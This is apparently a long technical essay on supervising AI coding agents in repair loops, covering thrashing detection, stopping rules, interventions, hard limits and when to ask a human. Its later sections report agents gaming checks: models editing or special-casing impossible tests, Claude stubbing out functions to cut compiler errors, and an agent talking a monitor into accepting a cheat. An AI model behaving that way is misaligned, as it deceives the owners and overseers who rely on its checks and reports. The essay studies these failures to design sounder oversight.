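### From the average task to a single run

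A falling curve can arise without any change in the model. Suppose that of 100 failing tasks, 50 are impossible and 50 have an even chance of being solved at every repair. The first repair solves about 25 tasks, the second 12 or 13, and the third 6. The gains halve each time, which is exponential decay with a λ of 0.69, close to the middle of Adnan and Kuhn's values. They shrink because solved tasks leave the pool, while each remaining solvable task still has a 50% chance in every round.

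This average is still useful when the supervisor knows nothing else. After three failed repairs, about 56 tasks remain and only 6 are solvable, so the next repair has about a 6% chance of succeeding. But a run that closed two findings in its last round is probably not working on one of the 50 impossible tasks. The supervisor should therefore use the average to set the starting odds, then adjust them based on the run's own findings.

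The same difficulty affects predictors that read an agent's record while it works. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) lists systems reported to use 13–26% fewer steps or 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens by predicting failure early. It examines how much of their accuracy remains when you compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

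In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that reading an agent's run added nothing measurable to predictions of failure once they accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability. They used 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on the issues in SWE-bench Verified. They measured the chance that a predictor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictors that read the run scored 0.62 to 0.63, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached 0.92.

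Each model had tried each issue only once in that data, so Shi and Assunção used a second set, with repeated runs of two older Llama models, to see how much luck matters. Differences between issues explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same issue explained 42%. So there was a lot of variation between runs to predict, but the predictors weren't capturing it.

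*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used far more repeated attempts, 147,002 runs in all. After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, its trained monitor ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance. By that point, the agent had run a test in 88% of the runs in the main collection but had edited code in only 33%.

This doesn't rule out the odds calculation, because a correction loop has better evidence. It has a list of findings after every round, and a finding that has come back three times is evidence about that particular run. Neither study tested that signal, but they give a reason to distrust a supervisor that predicts failure early in a run from how the run generally looks.

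Some runs lose their chance of success before any findings can return. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) continued 47 failed runs many times from intermediate points to find the step at which each lost that chance. The median step came 28% of the way through the run. In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit. The other seven gave no such sign, usually because the agent submitted a patch that didn't fix the issue.

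### Eleven days on one port

Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, considers elapsed time a poor guide to progress. An agent may be right to spend twenty minutes on a slow test, but not on switching between two incompatible designs. Hall looks for milestones against a fixed plan, test results that accumulate, and less work remaining over time.

The port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript applications, had all of these. Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work took eleven days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

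At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which served as the to-do list. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The tests made more than a million checks, and because they were written in TypeScript, the team could use them unchanged on the new code. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

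The last stretch could easily have been mistaken for thrashing. The full suite first passed on Windows on 11 May. On the most common type of Windows machine, more than 20 test runs then failed before the full suite passed again, and the team merged the new code on 14 May. A supervisor that treated every new Windows failure as a returned finding would have raised repeated alarms. Some of those failures may have come from new changes, since Sumner was also running loops to clean up the code. The supervisor could have used the names of the failing tests to tell which failures had really returned.

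The port is weaker evidence against short limits than its length suggests, because it consisted of many small loops. For each batch of errors, one Claude proposed a fix, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their suggestions. The port could have run for eleven days even with a limit of three or four repairs per finding, but the same limit on the whole project would have ended it on the first day.

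Sumner also supervised the loops. He spent most of the eleven days reading their output and having Claude change the loops when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The count of compiler errors would have fallen, and the odds calculation would have recorded each batch as a gain. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

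### Testing the slope

Some supervisors fit a trend line to the number of findings instead of sorting rounds into kinds. LoopGain, an open-source Python package, takes one number per round, such as the count of failing tests, and fits a straight line to its logarithm, which falls in a straight line when a loop removes the same share of its findings each round. LoopGain then applies a t-test, which divides the slope by its standard error to judge whether chance alone could have produced it. If the slope is clearly negative, the loop is converging and may continue. If there is no clear slope, LoopGain uses the values' scatter around the line to distinguish a stalled loop from an oscillating one. It stops an oscillating loop at once but waits for a second reading before stopping a stalled one. In both cases, it returns the version with the fewest errors.

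The documentation recommends running the test on at least six rounds, because with four the slope has to be more than 4.3 times its margin of error to count. In the shop's slow run, the slope after six rounds is already about 4.8 times its margin of error, so LoopGain would let the run continue where a two-round patience window would stop it.

LoopGain has more trouble with the thrashing run. After eight rounds, the slope of the fitted line is still about 4.1 times its margin of error, largely because of the early drop from six findings to one. Under LoopGain's published conditions, a loop also counts as converging if the error has fallen to half its starting value or less, which would remain true in this run for as long as one finding was open. Taken literally, these conditions would let the run continue to the default limit of 50 rounds. The documentation says elsewhere that LoopGain can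 stop at a plateau of two failing tests, so the code may apply the conditions differently. Fitting the line only to recent rounds would help, but LoopGain would then receive a count of one four times in a row and report a stall. It can't detect that two findings are alternating, because it receives only the number of findings.

A t-test also assumes that the deviations from the line are independent, but they seldom are for successive versions of the same work. If the supervisor repeats a test with a 5% error rate after every round, the chance of at least one error rises above 5%. Wald's limits, unlike an ordinary t-test, allow for repeated checks.

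LoopGain's documentation reports that the package cut spending by 92.8% compared with a fixed limit of 20 rounds in 2,000 paired trials, and classified 1,000 simulated runs with 98.8% accuracy. The savings are about 96% for loops that usually succeed quickly, which suggests that the fixed-limit loops kept running to round 20 even after they had succeeded. If so, any sensible stopping rule would have saved a great deal. All these figures come from the project itself, and no independent tests seem to exist. The package is still an early alpha release and may change.

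### Calibrating on logged runs

The shop can replace the invented chances with ones estimated from its own past runs. It needs the list of findings from every round and the outcome of each run. It can then replay each log up to a given round, work out what the supervisor would have decided, and compare that with what happened later.

The logs have to continue past the point where the new rule would stop the run, as the drafts did in Shrivastava's experiment. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a stopped run would have recovered. The shop could let a random tenth of its runs continue to a generous hard limit. Testing the saved versions from each round afterwards would also help, since the version that solved the task isn't always the last. *Termination Lag* (2026) does this for coding agents, measuring when a patch is already correct and therefore how much a perfect stopping rule could save.

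The shop can label each run by whether it closed its remaining findings within, say, the next ten rounds. This is better than defining thrashing as "three returned findings", which would make returns evidence of thrashing by definition. Hard tasks fail more often whatever the agent does, so the shop should compare runs on the same task, or at least on similar ones, and test the rule on tasks that it didn't use to estimate the chances.

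Estimating how often a rare event happens takes a lot of data. If 5 of 100 rounds in progressing loops were returns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If the rate in thrashing loops is 35%, one return would multiply the odds of thrashing by between about 3 and 16. With 50 returns in 1,000 rounds, that multiplier would be between 5 and 9. A small team may do best to start with cautious ratios and adjust them as its logs grow.

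The supervisor's probabilities also need checking. When it puts the chance of thrashing near 40% in a round, the run should turn out to be thrashing about 40% of the time. If the figure is only 15%, the supervisor will interrupt people too often, even if it is good at ranking which runs are more likely to be thrashing.

Srinivasan and colleagues show why a replay should include the option of doing nothing. They replayed rules that abandoned unpromising runs and restarted the task, using other recorded attempts as the restarts. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, stopping runs with their trained monitor solved up to 1.98 percentage points more issues than stopping the same share at random, but almost all of that advantage came from leaving easy issues alone. Letting every run continue solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings.

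Replaying the shop's logs can show that a run kept thrashing for 20 more rounds, but it can't show what would have happened if the supervisor had sent a different correction in round 6, or what a person would have answered if asked.

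## Responses short of asking a human, and hard limits

In round 6 of the shop's thrashing run, the page is too slow for the second time, and the supervisor puts the chance of thrashing at about 47%. It could ask a person now, but it has other options that don't take a person's time. These options change different things, so which one fits depends on the cause.

| Response | What it changes | Causes it can address |
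|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agent learns that it is repeating itself | Lost context |
| Blocked repeat | The agent can't take the same step again | Lost context, uninformative corrections |
| One narrow correction | The agent gets one fault, the evidence and a test for the repair | Uninformative corrections, requirements that only seem to conflict |
| New plan | The approach | A goal that the present approach can't reach |
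| Fresh start | The agent works without the old transcript | A context full of failed attempts |
| Stronger model | What the agent is able to do | A goal beyond the present agent |
| Return to the best version | The files | None, but it limits the damage |
| Accepting only improvements | Which versions survive | Repairs that break something else |

None of these responses helps if the check rejects good work. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran into this problem before testing any agents. They wrote a program to score patches by running each project's tests. When they tried it on 50 patches they knew to be correct, faults in the program caused 23 to fail. A supervisor can take the same precaution by running the check on a version that a person has already accepted.

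### Warnings and blocked repeats

The lightest response that reaches the agent is a message saying that it is repeating itself. When the genetics agent in *RADAgent* keeps making the same tool call, the program sends it a message to stop using tools and write its final report. This warning ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two continued until they reached the limit of 200 tool calls.

Of the 12 steps in which the warning ended the loop, 8 succeeded and 4 failed. The paper attributes these loops to the model failing to detect that a task is complete, so a message to "stop and report" is close to the right remedy. It would help the shop's agent less, because that agent's page still doesn't pass.

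The paper also reports a replay of the loop with two scripted stand-ins for the model. One stopped at the first warning, and the other ran to the limit regardless of how many warnings it got. Because the scripts fixed both outcomes, the test shows that the warning reaches the agent but doesn't measure how often real agents heed it.

A supervisor can also start gently and become firmer. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes five actions for developers who use the company's service to run models from many providers: "observe", which only records the repetition; "steer", which sends the agent a message; "escalate", which runs the next turn on a stronger model rather than involving a person; "block", which refuses the repeated call; and "stop", which ends the run. The recommended settings use only "observe", "block" and "stop", in that order. A blocked call returns an error that explains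 the refusal, so the agent has a reason to try something else. The documentation gives no figures on how often any of the actions works.

A block is suited to actions that the agent repeats exactly. It wouldn't stop the shop's agent from writing the cache a little differently, and it could stop the agent from running a test that it needs. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, deals with the second problem by adding an "approve" action, which lets the agent carry on. Its SupervisorAgent uses simple rules to watch for errors, repetitive actions and very long tool outputs. A language model chooses a response only when a rule fires, and for repetitive actions it can send advice or approve. In one case, an agent was reading through a blog one screen at a time. The supervisor told it to use the search function, which cut the number of steps by 43% and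 the tokens by more than 70%.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, SupervisorAgent reduced token use by 29.7% and left the success rate at 50.9%. Little of that saving came from breaking loops. Without the part that shortens long tool outputs, the saving fell to 16%. Without the advice on repetitive behaviour, the saving rose slightly to 31.1%, but the success rate fell to 48.5%, so the advice may have helped the agent answer a few more questions. The supervisor itself used about 15% of all tokens.

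### One correction at a time

So far, the shop's supervisor has sent whichever finding was open. In round 6 it could instead state both requirements and what happened last time: "The page must load in time and show current prices. The cache you added after round 4 fixed the load time but made the prices out of date." The message is also short, which matters because Reitich's model broke more working programs when its prompt contained extra material.

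*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor built around corrections of this kind. A critic model reads the agent's record every five turns (every ten on the longest tasks), and also after events such as repeated commands, errors or a claim that the task is finished. It may make no comment. If it finds a problem, it opens a note with one issue, the evidence for it, the smallest change that would fix it, and a fixed test of whether the problem has gone. Only one note can be open at a time, so the agent doesn't get competing instructions.

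A separate call to the critic model has to approve every new note and every decision to close one. For example, it rejects notes that suggest optional tidying and reminders that add no new evidence. Opera records separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem is gone. In one example, the agent adds the safeguard recommended in the note, but the required test still fails. The note stays open, and the critic can change its advice but not the test.

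The table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, and the other two benchmarks have software engineering tasks.

| Benchmark | No critic | Opera | Opera without the approval calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 79.3% | 78.3% |
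| DeepSWE v1.1 | 32.4% | 41.3% | 36.9% |

The approval calls account for much of the gain, about two thirds of it on Terminal-Bench. This suggests many of the notes the critic proposed were useless or harmful. The evidence that Opera is better than other critics is weaker. Mei and colleagues adapted four of them to the same set-up, and the best came within two points of Opera on every benchmark, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

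Some of the gain may also come from the critic's greater ability. When Qwen3.8-27B acted as its own critic, it gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE, compared with 8.9 with the stronger critic. So the reviews and notes help even when the critic is no more capable than the agent, although they use more compute than the agent alone.

Telling an agent which tests its last patch failed may not help it do better. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent up to four rounds to fix each of 55 GitHub issues. After the first round, the agent received no information about its previous attempt, its previous patch alone, or the patch and the names of the tests that still failed. Across 1,650 runs, they found no detectable difference between the three conditions (p = 0.61).

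The information may still be useful. They estimate that a reliable test would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks, and they describe the result as "underpowered, not evidence of no effect".

### New plans, fresh starts and stronger models

A new plan helps when the agent has settled on an approach that can't work, as the shop's agent has with caching the whole page. But when the model replans, it may well repeat the old plan in new words. The supervisor can reduce this risk by listing the approaches that have failed and asking for one that isn't on the list.

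*RADAgent* puts tighter limits on its last resort, a repair agent. The agent must assign the fault to one of six categories, apply exactly one fix, starting with the least invasive kind, and rerun the step's checks. Applying one fix at a time lets anyone reading the record tell what worked. The repair agent was used nine times and reported six fixes. Five of the six passed the checks, but the agent strictly followed the one-fix rule in only four of them.

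A fresh start removes the old transcript, which suits an agent whose context is full of failed attempts. Adnan and Kuhn found that restarting raised the final accuracy of every model they tried. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites a system that saved tokens by restarting unpromising runs, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the replay by Srinivasan and colleagues, however, leaving runs alone almost always solved more issues with fewer tokens. The value of restarting therefore depends largely on how good the triggering signal is.

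If the agent is thrashing because it has lost context, a fresh start makes things worse unless the supervisor first saves a short list of decisions and the reasons for them.

A fresh start also doesn't remove blind spots that belong to the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 "workers", each either Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku, with different feedback and random seeds. In every round, the 30 workers together left at least one of the 55 tasks unsolved.

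Changing the model made a far bigger difference in that experiment than changing the feedback. Sonnet completely fixed 71–75% of the issues, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 fixed 29–38%. A supervisor can save money by switching to the stronger model for a single turn, as OpenRouter's ladder allows, or by using it only as a critic. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, the small Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from criticising itself, but at least 12.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic. On DeepSWE, however, Qwen3.5-9B solved nothing with or without a critic. If an agent can't carry out the advice, the supervisor has to replace it for that task.

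Success after a response doesn't prove that the response helped, because any further attempt has some chance of succeeding. Shi and Assunção recommend comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts. For example, a supervisor that sends a warning and grants three more rounds should be compared with one that grants three more rounds without a warning.

### Keeping the best version

The supervisor can restore the best version so far before the next round begins. This prevents later rounds from building on damaged files, but it doesn't change how the agent works. Under a stricter rule, the supervisor rejects every version that isn't better than the best so far.

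In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the strict rule while training two small models to write web pages. Another model scored each page from screenshots. The models being trained often produced a worse page after good advice, so Li and colleagues first tried penalising them for it. The models then revised less often, which avoided the penalty but also lost the gains from revising. Under the rule that replaced the penalty, a revision counts only if its score is strictly higher than the best so far. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten times per round. If all ten fail, the revising ends and the best version is kept.

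The rule raised the average score on a set of 300 tasks from 25.8 to 27.9 out of 100. That gain came from training small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the rule, so it may not carry over to a supervisor that applies the rule to a model that is already trained.

The rule also needs a reliable score. If ten new versions are exactly as good as the current one and all eleven scores vary at random, the current version will score highest only one time in eleven, so the rule will accept a worthless change about 91% of the time. Such false gains become rarer as the score to beat rises. Li and colleagues neither required a minimum gain nor scored a version twice, but a supervisor with a noisy reviewer should do at least one of these.

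A strict rule can also block a good approach. If the agent has to split the shop's page into two parts before it can cache one of them, the half-finished version may have more findings than the old one. Agyekum and Santos saw more than a third of broken checks pass again later in the run, and a strict rule would have rejected many of the rounds that led to those recoveries. One compromise is to let the agent work on a separate copy for a few rounds and apply the rule only at the end.

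### Requirements that conflict

Suppose first that the shop's two requirements only seem to conflict, because the agent could meet both by caching the page without its prices. A correction that names both requirements may be enough for the agent to find that solution, and so may a new plan or a stronger model. The agent learns only what not to do from a warning or a block.

Now suppose the conflict is real, because every price must come from a database that is too slow. A warning may stop the alternation for a while, and a block may rule out the cache, but neither can produce an acceptable page. A new plan, a fresh start or a stronger model can't either, because no acceptable version exists, although a stronger model may detect this sooner and report it.

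Accepting only improvements ends the thrashing, but the order of the agent's attempts then decides which requirement the shop gives up. The version in round 4 has one open finding, "page too slow". The version with the cache also has one, "prices out of date". Because they tie, the rule rejects the cache and the shop keeps a slow page with correct prices. If the agent had written the cache first, the shop would have ended up with a fast page and yesterday's prices. A weaker rule that also accepts ties would let the agent alternate between the two versions forever.

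### How an intervention can do harm

A response can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the model ranked failures above successes about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and had the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

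The table shows each agent's success rate without the intervention and with the best of its four versions. HotpotQA and GAIA are sets of questions, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks.

| Agent | HotpotQA alone | HotpotQA with intervention | GAIA alone | GAIA with intervention | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
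| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. Let f be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, s the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the other tasks that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

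f · s − (1 − f) · d,

which is positive only if

f > d / (s + d).

This is the fix-and-break condition applied to whole runs. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if more than about 82% of runs would otherwise fail, so the expected gain in success rate was 4 to 5 percentage points. The 56% figure is a rough estimate because so few runs succeeded without help.

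The formula doesn't include the predictor's accuracy, which affects s and d, but less than you might expect. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, interventions guided by the trained predictor lowered the success rate from 57% to 51%, and equally frequent interventions at random moments lowered it to 49%. A perfect predictor, which never intervened in a run that would have succeeded, would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points across the three agents. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11.

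Interventions in the first two steps caused almost all the damage. An agent that already had the right answer took the interruption as a sign that it was wrong, dropped the answer and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered further interventions until all three were used up. More informative messages did not reliably fix the problem. When the agents' own models wrote specific explanations in place of the generic warning, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without any intervention, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

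These were short tasks with simple interventions, and the predictor had no test results to use. A supervisor that waits for a returned finding is in a better position, because it intervenes in a run that has already failed the same check twice. Opera's results also show that careful interventions can help agents that usually succeed. But Mei and colleagues found that, with the stronger models they tested, advice both rescued more runs and caused more failures on tasks the models would otherwise have solved, perhaps because these models follow advice more readily.

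The formula also suggests an order for the responses if f is taken as the chance that this particular run will fail without intervention. A short factual correction that rescued 40% of failing runs and ruined 10% of the others would be worth sending once f exceeded 20%. For a response with the rates from the ALFWorld pilot, f would have to exceed 82%. If a thrashing run is bound to fail, the shop's supervisor could send the correction in round 6, when it estimates a 47% chance of thrashing, and should save the more disruptive response for round 7, when its estimate reaches 87%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the rates beforehand by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention.

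### The supervisor's own attempts

A supervisor that reacts to every new signal runs its own correction loop, which can also thrash. The shop's supervisor was thrashing when it alternated between "make the page faster" and "show current prices". A supervisor with more options can warn, replan, restart and warn again, and each change makes the agent's record look new enough that the detectors start over.

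RADAgent failed this way in a test with a missing file and no backup. It retried the same step five times until the run timed out, when it should have called its repair agent after the normal retry failed.

The remedy is to count the supervisor's attempts. OpenRouter lets developers cap how many times a whole conversation can switch to a stronger model, and the count survives pauses. Once the cap is reached, only the other actions on the ladder remain. A separate cap for each kind of response isn't enough, because a supervisor with six kinds and three attempts at each could interfere 18 times. The shop should count all responses to one finding together, and keep the count if the finding goes away and comes back. The supervisor can also fingerprint its own corrections, as it does the agent's actions. Similarly, Opera discards advice that repeats any it gave within the last six turns.

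A low cap on responses loses little, because each failure makes it more likely that the finding is impossible to resolve. If 30% of findings are impossible to resolve and each response has a 40% chance of resolving any of the others, a fourth response after three failures has only a 13% chance of working.

### Why one stop must be unconditional

The stopping rules described so far depend on what the agent does, so they may never end the run. The agent may never reach "no open findings", and a repeat detector misses changes that don't repeat but make no progress. OpenRouter also warns that if developers turn on "block" without "stop", a model can keep retrying the blocked call forever unless another condition ends the run.

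A hard limit on rounds doesn't have this weakness. If the limit is N and the loop has completed n rounds, N − n is a whole number that falls by 1 each round and can't go below 0. The loop therefore ends after at most N rounds, whatever the agent writes and whatever result the check returns.

The proof requires that nothing resets n, including a new plan, a fresh start or a switch of model, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Each round must also end, so commands that hang need a time limit. A spending limit is not a substitute, because a model that runs on the shop's own computer may cost nothing per call, and the loop would then never reach the limit. The supervisor should also check the remaining money before each call, since a check afterwards comes too late to stop a call that overspends.

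In July 2026, a scan of 6,549 agent projects found 68 unbounded loops in 47 of them, fewer than 1% of the projects. But one such loop can be expensive. Google Cloud and Mandiant reported a runaway accounting agent that cost roughly $50,000, and Semafor has described a smaller case with a bill of almost $500. An enforced limit of $100 would have prevented most of either bill.

### How costs multiply

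Retry limits at different levels multiply, so a loop with a limit at every level can still run up a large bill. Suppose the program that contacts the model tries each request up to five times, the agent tries each repair up to five times, and the supervisor runs the whole task up to five times. In the worst case, that makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 calls. Each limit is modest, and whoever set it may not have known about the others. A single budget for the whole task avoids this if every attempt at every level counts against it.

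Later rounds also cost more than earlier ones. A language model has no memory between calls, so the program usually sends the whole transcript each time. If each round adds m tokens, round t reads about t · m of them, and n rounds read

m · n(n + 1)/2.

If each round adds 5,000 tokens to a context that the agent rereads every round, the agent reads a total of 275,000 tokens over 10 rounds, 1,050,000 over 20 and 4,100,000 over 40. Each doubling of the rounds roughly quadruples the total. Many providers charge less for recently processed text, but the bill still grows faster than the number of rounds. The Ralph loop avoids this problem by starting each round with a fresh context.

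RADAgent shortens old tool outputs when the transcript becomes too long. Without this, its longest conversation would have reached about 150,000 tokens, more than four times the default limit of 32,768. Even so, the shop needs separate limits on rounds and spending, because neither the number of rounds nor the amount spent is a good guide to the other.

### Out of budget is not a result

A hard limit ends the loop regardless of the state of the work. If the supervisor records "finished" at that point, the shop may publish a page that still has an open finding. This mistake is easy to make with a rule like ReLook's, which returns the best version when the attempts run out, because even the best version may still be bad.

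Recording "failed" automatically would also be wrong. RADAgent runs its own check on the files after each step, regardless of what the agent reports. In 16 runs, it overruled the agent 15 times because the files were there and had the right structure. In nine of these cases the agent had reported a failure, and in the other six it had used up all 200 calls on a step that was already complete. By the paper's estimate, the overrides avoided about 4.6 hours of repeated computing.

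The supervisor should therefore separately record why the loop stopped and the check's result for the version it kept. Macedo's "exhausted" state covers the reason for stopping. Getting the result requires running the check one last time, so the budget has to leave room for that run.

That last run is only as reliable as the check that follows it. RADAgent's check tests whether the files exist and have the right form, and it caught only 39 of the 87 faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. In another test, with this check switched off, the agent replaced a corrupt file with the wrong one, and the program recorded a success.

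## The case for stopping automated steering and asking a human

A hard limit will eventually end the shop's thrashing run. Stopping earlier to ask the owner takes up a person's time, so the supervisor should do it only when there is reason to think an answer will help more than another few rounds. Conflicting requirements and missing information are reasons to ask a person, while the risk of cheating and the growing cost are reasons to stop, which the supervisor can do without asking anyone.

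### Choices that belong to the owner

If the database is too slow to supply fresh prices within the 0.2-second limit, the shop's requirements really do conflict. The owner could accept prices that are ten minutes old, accept a slower page or pay for a faster database. Old prices may oblige the shop to honour an offer that has ended, and a slow page may drive customers away. The owner bears these consequences, and nobody has authorised the agent to trade one requirement for the other. If the owner doesn't choose, the outcome depends on the order of the agent's attempts.

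Agents already ask people to make such choices. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 Claude Code turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were because Claude lacked a password or other access. These were ordinary sessions, so they don't show how many thrashing loops contain a real conflict.

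The argument fails when the requirements only seem to conflict, because then the agent can meet both and the owner has nothing to decide. The supervisor can test for this with little effort by sending the agent a correction that names both requirements. Suppose half of all such alternations are real conflicts, and the correction resolves 60% of the others. If the findings come back anyway, the chance of a real conflict rises from 50% to 71%, and to 86% after a second failure. These percentages are invented to illustrate why the supervisor should try the correction before it interrupts anyone.

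### Information that more rounds can't supply

Another round can teach the agent a lot about the code but nothing about the owner's preferences. The timing script measures the same load time whether the owner cares more about speed or about fresh prices, so even after fifty rounds the agent is no closer to knowing which matters more to the owner.

Yoko Li of the investment firm a16z ran into a similar limit in August 2026, in a trial described in the blog post *Knowing When to Stop* (which shares its title with the work on Bayes factors). Li gave Claude Code the Lighthouse task from Anthropic's guide. The agent raised the score of a deliberately broken page from 35 to 98 on its first try, for $0.35. Li then added 2.2 seconds of artificial delay, which capped the score at about 89, and asked for 100.

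The agent raised the score from 26 to 89 with the first $1.40, then spent another $2.84, 67% of the bill, without improving it. Around the fifth try it correctly identified the delay and declared the goal impossible, but the evaluator model sent it back 14 times. The agent kept compressing the same page and rerunning Lighthouse, and each turn cost more than the last because the transcript kept growing.

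The agent needed to know whether somebody could remove the delay and whether 89 would be good enough. Li could have answered both questions immediately. This was a single informal run with a deliberately impossible goal, so it doesn't show how often loops get into this position. The five-try limit in Anthropic's own example would also have ended the run at about the point where the agent gave up.

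A supervisor can't accept every agent's claim that a goal is impossible, because agents sometimes give up too early. But an evaluator that keeps comparing 89 with 100 isn't testing that claim. The supervisor could ask the agent for evidence, such as a measurement of the delay, and pass it to a person.

More rounds help when the agent consults a new source. It might find the reason for the 0.2-second rule in an old support ticket, or time the database and learn that the requirements can't both be met. The argument for asking a human applies to preferences and permissions that nobody has written down where the agent can look.

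### Cheating on checks that nobody can pass honestly

If a loop keeps sending an agent back to pass a check that no correct work can pass, the agent may eventually produce a version that passes but isn't what the owner wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens, using programming tasks from two existing benchmarks with the tests altered to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test expected 3. In a second variant, the tests also contradicted each other. The models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed, so any version that passed was a cheat. Some models changed the tests, and others wrote code that passed them without doing what the description asked.

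On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the tests had one wrong expected value and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On 103 short tasks with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

The experiment also compared a single submission with a loop that allowed up to ten and reported the failing tests each time. Averaged over the models, the loop raised the share of unaltered tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the rate of cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. If a share q of all tasks is impossible, the loop adds 3 · (1 − q) percentage points of real solutions and 5 · q points of cheating. These are equal when q is 37.5%, and most projects are probably well below that. But if an unnoticed cheat does ten times as much damage as an unsolved task, the break-even share falls to about 6%.

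Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the unaltered tasks as relatively small, so the models didn't use the phrase very often to avoid tasks they could have done.

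No human answered in this experiment. Ending the run was enough to produce the improvement, so the result is more direct evidence for stopping than for asking a human.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated. On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. A correction such as "two tests still fail" is closer to the looser prompt, and a loop repeats it every round.

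These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied three open models and found signs that failure itself makes a model more likely to cheat. Using everyday stories that contained no cheating, they extracted a signal inside the models that represents a task going badly. The signal rose as failures accumulated, and on hard or impossible coding tasks it rose over the turns before a model cheated.

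Moderately weakening the signal reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that the signal helps cause it. Weakening the signal further made the agent misread failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs that cheated from honest successes but not from honest failures, so its link to cheating differs between models.

A supervisor can't rely on catching the cheating afterwards. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for it, and the models caught 86–89% of the cheats on short tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One cheating agent convinced the monitor that its change was there to support older versions of the software.

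It is easier to accept an honest report of failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested six frontier models and instructed every agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it couldn't complete the task as specified. A correction loop can include the same instruction, but the message then has to end the run or reach a person, because an evaluator like the one in Li's trial would send the agent back to work.

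### Costs and side effects

The money wasted in Li's trial is a weak argument for asking a human. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, a ten-minute interruption costs $10, more than three times the $2.84 wasted. On cost alone, the loop should have stopped and left a report for someone to read later. Asking is easier to justify on cost when many agents share a long transcript or a loop has no spending limit, as the runaway bills mentioned earlier show.

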